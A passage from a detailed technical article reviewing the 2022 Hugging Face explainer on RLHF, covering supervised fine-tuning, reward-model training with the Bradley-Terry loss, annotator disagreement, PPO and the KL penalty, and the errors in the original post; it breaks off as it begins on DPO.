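# The Hugging Face explainer "Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) and its influence

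## What the explainer is and where its procedure begins

*Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* is a blog post that teaches RLHF to readers who know some machine learning but are new to the method. Nathan Lambert, Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla published it on 9 December 2022 on the blog of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts machine learning models, datasets and code. RLHF is a method of training a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write answers that people prefer. People compare answers that the model has written, a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will like, and the first model is then trained to write answers that the second model scores highly.

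Nine days earlier OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Its announcement said the model was trained with RLHF, using the same methods as InstructGPT, an earlier set of OpenAI models. That made the term famous, but a newcomer who wanted to learn the whole procedure had to piece it together from research papers. The reading list at the end of the Hugging Face post includes about a dozen on language models, among them OpenAI's work on summarizing text and browsing the web, DeepMind's on answering with quotations, and Anthropic's on a helpful and harmless assistant. Lambert and his co-authors first asked ChatGPT to explain RLHF. They thought it did surprisingly well but left gaps, and they wrote the post to fill them.

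Lambert was new to the subject too. His doctorate at Berkeley was in robotics and reinforcement learning, according to a speaker biography from the conference organizer AI Engineer. In the preface to his later textbook for Manning, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), he recalls working at Hugging Face when ChatGPT appeared, and in the book itself he dates his move into the field to an RLHF team he built shortly after its release. He told a Stanford audience, in the talk *Aligning Open Language Models*, that he came "from the RL side" and had been learning natural language processing since.

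Most of the knowledge in the post came from Castricato. Lambert acknowledges this in *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, an episode of his podcast Interconnects, where he recalls asking Castricato, "hey, how does RLHF work? I need to write this blog post." Castricato was then at CarperAI, a group that built open-source software for RLHF on large models. By Castricato's account, the group grew out of a project with Havrilla. The two had copied TRL, an RLHF library by von Werra that was no longer maintained, intending only to add support for larger training runs. They ended up rewriting it as TRLX, and CarperAI formed around the result. The post had four authors, Lambert and von Werra from Hugging Face and Castricato and Havrilla from CarperAI.

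This origin is mostly a strength, since in 2022 few people outside the large laboratories had tried to run RLHF at scale and could talk about it. But two of the three libraries the post recommends were the authors' own, which is a reason to discount its description of TRLX as "production-ready".

### What a language model learns, and why that is not enough

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program samples one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model on a very large body of text so that the tokens which actually came next get high probability. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

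$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. At one in a hundred it adds about 4.6.

This formula does not measure the quality of the text. A model with a low loss imitates web pages, books and code well, including the bad ones. In an example from Lambert's textbook, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further after pretraining, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the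 paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The Hugging Face post opens by explaining why nobody has the obvious remedy, a loss function that measures quality directly. A story should be creative, an informative text should be true, and a code snippet should run, but there is no formula for creativity or truth. Researchers had long used automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written reference, so a good answer in different words scores badly. People can often recognize quality that they could not define or produce. Lambert gives the example of poems in *Lecture 1* of a later course, where picking the better of two is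 easy but writing a masterpiece is hard.

From 2024 onward, developers treated the code example differently from the other two, because a computer can run a program and check the result. They built a separate kind of training on such checks, and Lambert and his colleagues named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers still use human preference for qualities that no program can check.

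The post then divides RLHF into three steps. The first is to pretrain a language model. In the second, people rank answers to the same prompt, and these rankings are used to train a reward model to predict, as a single number, how much people would like a given answer to a prompt. In the third, a copy of the language model, called the policy, answers new prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy's token probabilities move further from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Without this penalty, the policy can drift into gibberish that the reward model scores highly.

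### The starting model

Learners are most likely to go wrong at step one, which takes up only a few paragraphs of the post. Lambert and his co-authors start from a pretrained model, which can be fine-tuned on additional text first but "does not necessarily need to be". They mention that OpenAI fine-tuned on "preferable" text by human writers, and that Anthropic trained its model to behave as though it had already read a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. They treat both as expensive extras that a reader doesn't need in order to understand RLHF. In the next sentence, they write that the core requirement for starting is "a model that responds well to diverse instructions".

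These statements pull against each other. A model fresh from pretraining does not respond well to diverse instructions, as the Llama example shows. Something has to turn it into one that does, and in nearly every recipe since, that something has been the step the post calls optional. Its usual name is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, except that the data are pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$, and the loss counts only the tokens of the answer:

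$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This is step one in the InstructGPT recipe. Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model from 2020, and hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts. Some prompts came from users of OpenAI's interface, and the contractors wrote others themselves. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts and answers, going through the dataset 16 times. In step two, the contractors ranked the models' answers to prompts from a set of 33,000, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Step three was PPO on 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers. In the final version, the team also mixed in some pretraining updates because PPO alone had made the model worse at several public language tests.

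Both accounts therefore have three steps, but the steps do not match:

| Stage | Hugging Face post | Ouyang and colleagues | Lambert's textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Step 1 | Taken as given | Taken as given |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Optional part of step 1 | Step 1 | Step 1 |
| Reward model | Step 2 | Step 2 | Step 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Step 3 | Step 3 | Step 3 |

The difference goes beyond numbering, because InstructGPT uses the fine-tuned model in every later stage. That model generated most of the answers that the contractors ranked. The reward model started as a copy of a fine-tuned model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. The policy also started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, which served as the reference model in the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues also shifted the reward scores so that the contractors' demonstrations from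 the fine-tuning stage averaged zero. A reader who follows the post literally and skips fine-tuning has to find a substitute for all of these.

A decent starting model also matters because reinforcement learning can only increase the probability of outputs the policy already produces some of the time. If nearly every sample for a question is rambling web text, the reward model has few good answers to reward, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the rambling.

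In the contractors' judgment, supervised fine-tuning improved on GPT-3, and reinforcement learning added a good deal more. They liked plain GPT-3 least, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt better, the fine-tuned model better still, and the models trained with PPO best. At the largest size, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, to GPT-3 with the example prompt about 71% of the time, and to the fine-tuned model about 73% of the time. The comparison did not include a model that went from GPT-3 straight to PPO, so it cannot show that the supervised step was necessary.

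The post's word "optional" can be read charitably as referring to fine-tuning on expensive human text, and in that sense it was true in 2022. A prompt with examples takes a pretrained model part of the way to responding to instructions, and Anthropic's method did not depend on thousands of answers by hired writers. Reinforcement learning can also work directly on a pretrained model in some settings. Lambert notes in the textbook that such models can learn to reason at length from mathematics problems alone, but those problems have checkable answers, and the post is about human preferences.

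Lambert has since changed his emphasis on supervised fine-tuning. The first step in his textbook is to train a language model that can follow users' questions. He calls instruction tuning "a prerequisite to RLHF" and writes that modern models trained with RLHF always use it. The step has also grown, from on the order of 10,000 examples for InstructGPT to about a million for Tülu 3, which Lambert helped build at the Allen Institute for AI in 2024. Other models wrote most of the Tülu 3 examples. Lessons based on the post would benefit from restoring supervised fine-tuning as a separate step between pretraining and the reward model.

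### An error about size, and the later revisions

In the same part of the post, Lambert and his co-authors mistakenly write that OpenAI used "a smaller version of GPT-3" for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest is the full GPT-3. The post gives the right figure further down, where it contrasts OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model with its 6-billion-parameter reward model. The mistake may come from the InstructGPT paper's best-known result, that contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion GPT-3. It could leave a reader thinking that OpenAI had tried RLHF only on a smaller model, when the team had already run it at full scale. The post also gives inconsistent figures for Anthropic's models, which range from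 10 million to 52 billion parameters in the passage on pretraining and from 10 billion to 52 billion in the passage on reward models.

These discrepancies remain after several rounds of correction. The Hugging Face post now online is a revised version of the one published on 9 December 2022. It refers in the past tense to a lecture on 13 December, and its reading list includes the 2023 paper on Llama 2. According to the acknowledgments, Robert Kirk corrected factual errors about particular implementations, Stas Bekman fixed typos and confusing phrases, and Peter Stone, Khanh X. Nguyen and Yoav Artzi helped extend the related work further back. Igor Kotenkov found a technical error in the KL penalty that affected the formula, the diagram and the text.

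The acknowledgments are undated, and the revisions did not update the rest of the text. The explainer still calls ChatGPT the "most recent success" of RLHF and states that there is "currently" only one large preference dataset for general language models. Both statements describe December 2022, although the page also mentions a paper from 2023.

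## Training the reward model, and the questions left open about human data

In the Hugging Face post, step two trains the reward model that is used to train the policy in step three. The prompts come from an existing dataset, the starting model writes the answers, and people compare them. The reward model learns from their choices. It has to output a single number because the reinforcement learning algorithms in step three maximize one quantity.

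The post points to Anthropic's data as an example. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was collected. Most of the workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A worker typed a request into a chat window, saw two answers, and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two. They also marked how strong each preference was. The team dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as plain wins and losses. At one point, about 20 people supplied some 80% of the data.

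Lambert and his co-authors explain that people are asked to compare answers rather than grade them because their values differ, which makes their grades uncalibrated and noisy. People also use rating scales differently. Two people can agree about which answer is better even if one usually gives sixes and the other eights, and a comparison removes that difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, adds that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two is more accurate. On Latent Space's podcast episode *RLHF 201*, Lambert recalled that many people had tried to train reward models on ratings from 0 to 10 and that "It didn't really work." This is a practitioner's recollection, not a controlled experiment, but later practice has mostly used comparisons too.

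A comparison also loses information, because the preferred answer may still be bad. Lambert said on the same podcast that when Hugging Face bought its own preference data, so many of the comparisons were between two bad answers that the team didn't know whether it could use the data.

### The formula the post leaves out

The post never gives the loss function for the reward model, which is the main gap in this step. Nearly everyone uses a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ depends on the two scores:

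$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become probable. With $y_c$ as the chosen answer and $y_r$ as the rejected one, the loss on one comparison is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the scores were swapped, the predicted probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training pushes the gap up in proportion to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the model learns most from the comparisons it gets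 wrong.

In *Q&A 2*, a lecture from the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert corrects his earlier derivation of this loss, which maximized the probability of a choice and then took the logarithm. The order makes no difference for a single comparison, but over a dataset the logarithm has to come before the average. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the responses people chose in two comparisons, and another assigns 0.5 to both. Their average probabilities are the same, but their average losses are 1.20 and 0.69, because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Anthropic's papers write the same loss as $\log(1 + e^{r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)})$.

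The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2, and the model could add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. The loss therefore doesn't make a score of 1.2 on one prompt comparable with a score of 0.8 on another. OpenAI shifted its scores by a single constant for the whole model, which leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

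Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also got more comparisons from each labeling task by asking a contractor to rank between four and nine answers to one prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. These pairs overlap heavily, since each answer appears in $K-1$ of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same update and averaging their losses. This also took less compute, because the model had to process each answer only once.

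### What Elo has to do with it

The post's explanation of how comparisons become numbers is the passage most likely to mislead a learner. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all trained their reward models directly on people's choices, without first converting them into target scores. In the post's account, people compare the outputs of two models, an Elo system produces a ranking "of the models and outputs relative to each-other", and the rankings "are normalized into a scalar reward signal for training". Wikipedia's article on RLHF later repeated the idea. A reader will conclude that the rankings are rescaled into targets that the reward model learns to reproduce.

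The confusion is understandable, because the mathematics is nearly identical. Elo ratings come from chess. If players A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the expected share of wins for A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}.$$

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with base 10 in place of $e$ and a divisor of 400. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic report that one point of reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points. A gap of 174 Elo points therefore means a 73% chance of winning, the same as the gap of 1 in the worked example above. They called the two scales conceptually interchangeable but kept both names to avoid confusion, using Elo scores for whole models that workers had compared and preference-model scores for single texts.

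DeepMind was less careful about the names. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the reward model of its chatbot, Sparrow, as predicting an "Elo" score for each answer. The post's reading list includes this paper, which may be the source of the post's wording. But Sparrow's reward model was also trained directly on people's choices, using the same kind of formula extended to more than two answers.

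The main difference is that chatbot rankings rate whole models, while a reward model rates individual answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models and vote. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models, or roughly 8,000 per model, which is plenty for a stable rating. An answer in a preference dataset is usually compared with just one other answer, once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that this is far below the number of comparisons that theory requires for ranking the answers as if they were players. Even in OpenAI's rankings, an answer was compared only with the three to eight others for the same prompt.

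Reward models get around the shortage by using the same parameters to score every text, so a judgment about one poem also changes the scores of other poems. The model can then score an answer that nobody has compared with anything, as step three requires. A table of Elo ratings cannot do this because it stores a separate rating for each text.

The word "normalized" does describe a real step, but a later one. OpenAI shifted the scores of its finished reward model, and DeepMind rescaled Sparrow's scores by a running mean and standard deviation before adding them to its other rewards. Someone teaching from the post could explain reward model training with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of Elo, and keep Elo as a way to compare finished models.

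### How big, and starting from what

The post notes as a curiosity that companies chose reward models of very different sizes. OpenAI paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, while DeepMind used 70 billion for both. Anthropic's sizes ran from 13 million to 52 billion, though the post gives inconsistent figures for them. Lambert and his co-authors suggest that a reward model needs about as much capacity to understand a text as the policy needs to write it.

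OpenAI's choice doesn't fit that intuition well. Ouyang and colleagues made it to save computation and because they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. DeepMind's choice of equal sizes was also partly practical. The team started both models from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, froze its first 64 layers and trained only the last 16, so that the policy and the reward models could share most of their parameters in memory.

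Still, there is decent evidence that larger reward models work better. Anthropic found that accuracy rose fairly steadily with size and that larger reward models were more robust to over-optimization. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, also found that larger reward models were more accurate. Meta built its reward models from versions of the chat model itself so that both would have the same knowledge, since a reward model with less knowledge could end up rewarding invented facts. The intuition in the post therefore describes a preference that many teams share, but OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model shows that it is not a requirement.

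The post also mentions Anthropic's preference model pretraining without explaining it. In this step, the reward model trains on a large set of existing comparisons before it trains on the workers' choices. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and use data, reports that these comparisons came from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and that community votes showed which texts people preferred. Votes are a crude measure of quality, but they are free, and training on them teaches the model to rank texts, so it needs fewer expensive labels afterwards.

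### Cost, and the turn to AI feedback

In its discussion of open problems, the post estimates that most applications use about 50,000 labelled preferences, and that even this is probably more than an academic laboratory can afford. The figure was reasonable for 2022 if a label means one ranking of the responses to a prompt, since OpenAI had rankings for 33,000 prompts. It is low if each label compares only two responses, because Anthropic collected about 162,000 such comparisons over three rounds.

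Within a year the largest projects had far exceeded these numbers. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. On Latent Space, Lambert estimated their cost at 6 to 8 million dollars, after an earlier estimate that was several times too high because he had confused conversations with individual turns. In his Interconnects interview with Castricato in early 2024, he guessed that closed models such as Google's Gemini used 10 million or more, while open projects still used 50,000 to 100,000. These are an informed outsider's guesses, as the companies publish little. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives only the percentage of comparisons in each category, including 82% for general English and 7% for coding.

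The post's judgment still holds for a smaller buyer. *Preference Data*, a chapter in the online edition of Lambert's textbook, describes a modest contract with a data company for about $500,000. Batches arrive weekly over about six weeks, and the buyer should expect to throw out much of the early work. One of the Latent Space hosts used a round figure of $10 a label, and at that price $500,000 buys 50,000 labels.

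The same host put the price of a label from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, at about a tenth of a cent. Human labels cost about ten thousand times as much, and many teams stopped using them. Anthropic had introduced an alternative, Constitutional AI, in December 2022, the same month as the post. In this method, people write a list of principles, and a language model judges which of two answers follows them better. These judgments replace human labels. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, applied the idea to general chat. It used direct scores, which the post advises against, but had GPT-4 assign them instead of people. GPT-4 scored several answers to each prompt, and users of the data typically pair the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one chosen at random.

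Estimates of the quality of these cheap labels differ. Lambert roughly estimated that people agree with one another 60 to 70% of the time and that GPT-4 reaches about 80%. On Meta's test of helpfulness, GPT-4 picked the answer that Meta's annotators had preferred 58.6% of the time, against 63.2% for Meta's own reward model. The comparison favours Meta's model, which had been trained on choices by the same workforce under the same guidelines, but it also shows that a general-purpose judge's preferences may differ from those a developer wants to teach. According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook, language models acting as judges still tend to trail trained reward models on the relevant benchmarks.

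More recently, developers have also begun giving the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for one prompt. The judge, a language model, checks an answer against each item. Sparrow used an early form of this approach before the post appeared. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 general rules, such as not offering financial advice, and asked workers to try to make the chatbot break one rule at a time and then report whether it had. They trained a separate reward model to predict violations. Narrow questions are easier to answer than "which is better?", but the workers still sometimes disagreed about whether the chatbot had broken a rule.

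### The single public dataset

Lambert and his co-authors identify Anthropic's dataset as the only large one and contrast it with a couple of "smaller-scale" datasets for specific tasks, such as OpenAI's summarization data. By Meta's count in *Llama 2*, the summarization set was slightly larger, with 176,625 comparisons to Anthropic's 166,353, but Anthropic's was the only large one for general conversation.

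This shortage eased quickly. Meta's list from July 2023 has seven public datasets with about 1.5 million comparisons in total. Two of the datasets came from the post's authors. Lambert had worked on a set of more than a million pairs from StackExchange, and Havrilla had released a smaller synthetic set. Meta found that mixing the public data into its own did no harm.

More public data would be of limited help, however, because a reward model scores the answers of one particular policy and works best when trained on data from that policy or a closely related one. Lambert guessed that if Meta had released all its comparisons, other people would have found 20 to 40% of them useful. Contracts with data companies also often forbid publication. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected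 it. The largest recent human datasets are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

### Annotators who disagree

The last data problem, disagreement among annotators, has proved the hardest. The post warns that annotators often disagree, which adds variance to data that have no ground truth. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where random choices between two answers would agree 50% of the time. This disagreement also limits how well reward models can predict human choices. Lambert told Latent Space that they typically match the human's choice in 65 to 75% of test comparisons.

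Reward models agree with annotators less often when the two answers are close in quality. When Meta's annotators had marked an answer as significantly better, the helpfulness reward model agreed with them 80.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% when they had marked it as negligibly better or were unsure. Meta tried to use these ratings in training by subtracting a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores, with a larger margin for clearer preferences. With a margin of 1, a pair of answers scored 1.2 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. According to Lambert's textbook, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk as the project grew.

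People also sometimes misjudge answers when there is a clear ground truth. Anthropic's workers often preferred answers containing broken web links. In one of Anthropic's test examples, a reward model scored a confident but partly wrong explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance.

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can still learn from judgments that disagree. If 73 of 100 people prefer one answer, the loss over all 100 judgments is lowest when the gap in scores is about 1, so the model learns from the split how far apart the answers are. But very different situations can produce the same split. Everyone might find the first answer slightly better, with some people choosing the other by mistake, or 73 people might strongly want a short answer while 27 just as strongly want a long one. The reward model learns the same gap in both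 cases, and the policy then learns to give the answers that the 73 prefer.

Developers often make this worse by taking a majority vote first. The labels then appear unanimous, and the loss keeps widening the gap without limit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained on majority votes with models trained on the actual proportions, and with models that predict both an average score and a spread. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a whole distribution of quality for each answer. It filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors and treats the remaining variation as real. But it considers only variation among people who agree on which answer is better and differ on how bad the other one is, which leaves out those who would choose the opposite answer.

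*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that much disagreement among annotators reflects several acceptable readings of a request, and that majority voting hides all but one. It cites work by Ali and colleagues showing that annotators' demographics and the handling of their disagreements can change how the trained model behaves. However, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), on reward models trained on data that people and language models curated together, reports that keeping opposite preferences in the data tended to teach the model accidental features like formatting. Its remedy was to state which quality was being compared in each pair of responses.

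When a Latent Space host asked how RLHF deals with the impossibility theorems about combining different people's preferences, Lambert answered that developers "just aggregate". He thinks this causes few problems because companies avoid contested questions and mostly collect preferences about correctness and style. That is plausible for a coding assistant, but less so for a chatbot that answers questions about politics or grief.

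A more basic problem is that annotators may not always have a preference to collect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers in an annotation task reflect no underlying preference, because people make up a choice when they are required to give one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which is about how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, offers limited support for this. Ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side 68% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. If people agree with themselves about as often as they agree with strangers, some of what the post calls disagreement between annotators is inconsistency within each annotator, which a larger or more diverse workforce would not remove.

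## Fine-tuning with PPO, and the questions left open about the algorithm

The third step starts with a policy that writes answers and a reward model that scores them. The Hugging Face post describes this step in reinforcement learning terms. An action is the policy's choice of one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. An observation is the text so far. Because any sequence of tokens is possible, there are about $10^{47}$ different observations of just ten tokens.

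The policy acts once per token, but the reward model scores only the finished answer, a mismatch the post doesn't address. A reader of another early explainer, TechTalks' *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* (2023), asked in the comments how the method divides one reward among 16 tokens. Lambert writes in his textbook that RLHF gives the reward to the whole response, as if it were a single action, and usually applies no discount, so a reward at the end counts in full for the first token. The post also never mentions the value model, which PPO trains to predict future reward from a partial answer. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome was than the value model had predicted. PPO therefore involves running four large models at once (the policy, reference model, reward model and value model), which is a good part of why people wanted to replace it.

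### The reward, worked through

The post gives the reward as the reward model's score minus $\lambda$ times the KL term. Written out for one answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it is

$$r = r_\theta(x,y) - \lambda \sum_t \big(\log \pi(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big),$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi(y_t)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the answer's token at position $t$, after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. The difference between the two logarithms is the log of the ratio between the probabilities, or log ratio for short. Take an answer of three tokens:

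| Token | Policy's probability | Reference model's probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |

The log ratios sum to 2.08. If the reward model scores the answer 2.0 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the reward is $2.0 - 0.1 \times 2.08 = 1.79$.

Now suppose the policy finds a string of gibberish that the reward model scores 3.0. The reference model assigns the string a very low probability, so the log ratios sum to 25 and the reward is $3.0 - 2.5 = 0.5$, which is lower than the sensible answer's. But this depends on $\lambda$. At 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the gibberish would get 2.5 and the sensible answer 1.96. With these made-up scores, the gibberish gets the higher reward when $\lambda$ is below about 0.044, and a developer can't work out from the theory where that threshold lies for a real reward model.

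OpenAI's first attempt at RLHF on language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), got around this by choosing a target for the KL divergence and adjusting $\lambda$ automatically to meet it. According to *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, each adjustment changed $\lambda$ by at most 2%, raising it when the policy had drifted further than the target and lowering it when the policy had drifted less. Someone still had to choose the target, and in the 2019 experiments, letting the policy move further from its starting point raised the reward but made the text less natural.

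The sum of log ratios for one answer is only an estimate of the KL divergence. It is negative when the reference model assigns the answer a higher probability than the policy does, and the penalty then adds to the reward. Its average over many answers from the policy approaches the KL divergence, which is never negative.

### What PPO does with the reward

PPO looks at each token in an answer and compares the probability the policy gives it now with the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. Call the ratio of the two $\rho$ and the token's advantage $A$. PPO maximizes

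$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.4, and an update has raised it to 0.6. The ratio is 1.5. With an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the two candidates are 1.5 and 1.2, and PPO takes the smaller, 1.2. Raising the token's probability further leaves the value at 1.2, so the policy has nothing more to gain from it on this batch. If the advantage is $-1$, the candidates are $-1.5$ and $-1.2$, and the smaller is the unclipped one. PPO therefore keeps its full incentive to undo an increase in a bad token.

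Lambert and his co-authors describe PPO as using a constraint on the gradient to keep an update from destabilizing training. That is close enough for an introduction, though PPO's clipping only removes the incentive to move the policy past a set limit, so an update can still overshoot it.

Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both limit how much the policy changes. Clipping limits how far the policy can move from its version a few updates earlier, while the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the frozen reference model. With clipping alone, many small changes could still add up to a policy that produces gibberish.

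The post does not explain enough for a reader to implement any of this. Von Werra later helped to fill the gap with *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024), which works through OpenAI's 2019 code, rebuilds it in current software and records the details that people tend to miss.

### The corrected error, and two that remain

The error Igor Kotenkov reported was about which model generates the text. In the corrected account, only the policy generates an answer, and the reference model assigns a probability to each token in that answer. The diagram still appears to show both models generating their own answers, so the authors have added a note saying that they don't.

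The original text apparently described the step as the diagram shows it, with two answers and a penalty on the difference between them. *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, a survey that first appeared in March 2023, likewise describes the two models as each generating an output and defines the penalty as the KL divergence between the outputs. TechTalks also equated KL divergence with the difference between the two models' outputs. This is a mistake, because KL divergence compares probabilities, and two finished texts have no probabilities to compare until a model assigns them. It is a natural mistake, so neither example proves copying.

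The correction also missed the post's statement that developers approximate the KL divergence "via sampling from both distributions", which contradicts the note a few paragraphs further down. In the code in Lambert's textbook, only the policy generates text, and each model then processes the generated tokens in one pass. Because the samples come from the policy, the penalty is large where the policy has become likely to generate text that is unlikely under the reference model, and small where the policy has merely stopped generating text it used to generate.

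The other uncorrected error concerns the pretraining updates that OpenAI mixed into InstructGPT's training. Lambert and his co-authors write that these gradients came "from the human annotation set". They did not. Ouyang and colleagues drew the text at random from the data used to pretrain GPT-3, and Lambert's textbook now describes it as documents from the pretraining corpus. The full objective was

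$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining data}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward above, including the penalty. The second term has nothing to do with the policy's answers, so it isn't part of the reward function either, as the post implies. It is ordinary next-token prediction, there to stop the model forgetting skills that the contractors' prompts never exercised. A stronger KL penalty could not do the same job. OpenAI tried raising $\lambda$ a hundredfold and some of the losses on public tests remained. More text from annotators would have been a poor remedy for those losses, and a reader who believes the post will misunderstand why the term exists.

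Specialists still get the KL term wrong, in a different way. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that several open-source projects and papers put the KL estimate directly into the loss and let the software differentiate it, which generally gives the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) works out the simplest case. The reference model's probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters, so they drop out on differentiation, and the remaining gradient averages to zero. The penalty then adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference model. Training runs of this kind on mathematics problems were unstable. The paper cites TRL, von Werra's own library, among those with incorrect gradients.

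*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as in the post's formula, gives the right gradient when the policy learns from its own fresh samples. By this standard, the post's formula is better than much of the code written later.

### What became of PPO

Lambert and his co-authors saw no structural reason why another algorithm could not outperform PPO. They suggested offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset instead of fresh samples, and singled out implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). ILQL estimates from existing text how valuable each possible next token is and uses the estimates to steer generation. The attraction was not having to run a large reward model on every sample.

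They were right about offline training and wrong about the method. ILQL never became a standard part of published recipes. Five months after the post, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. It starts from the fact that the objective of step three has an exact solution:

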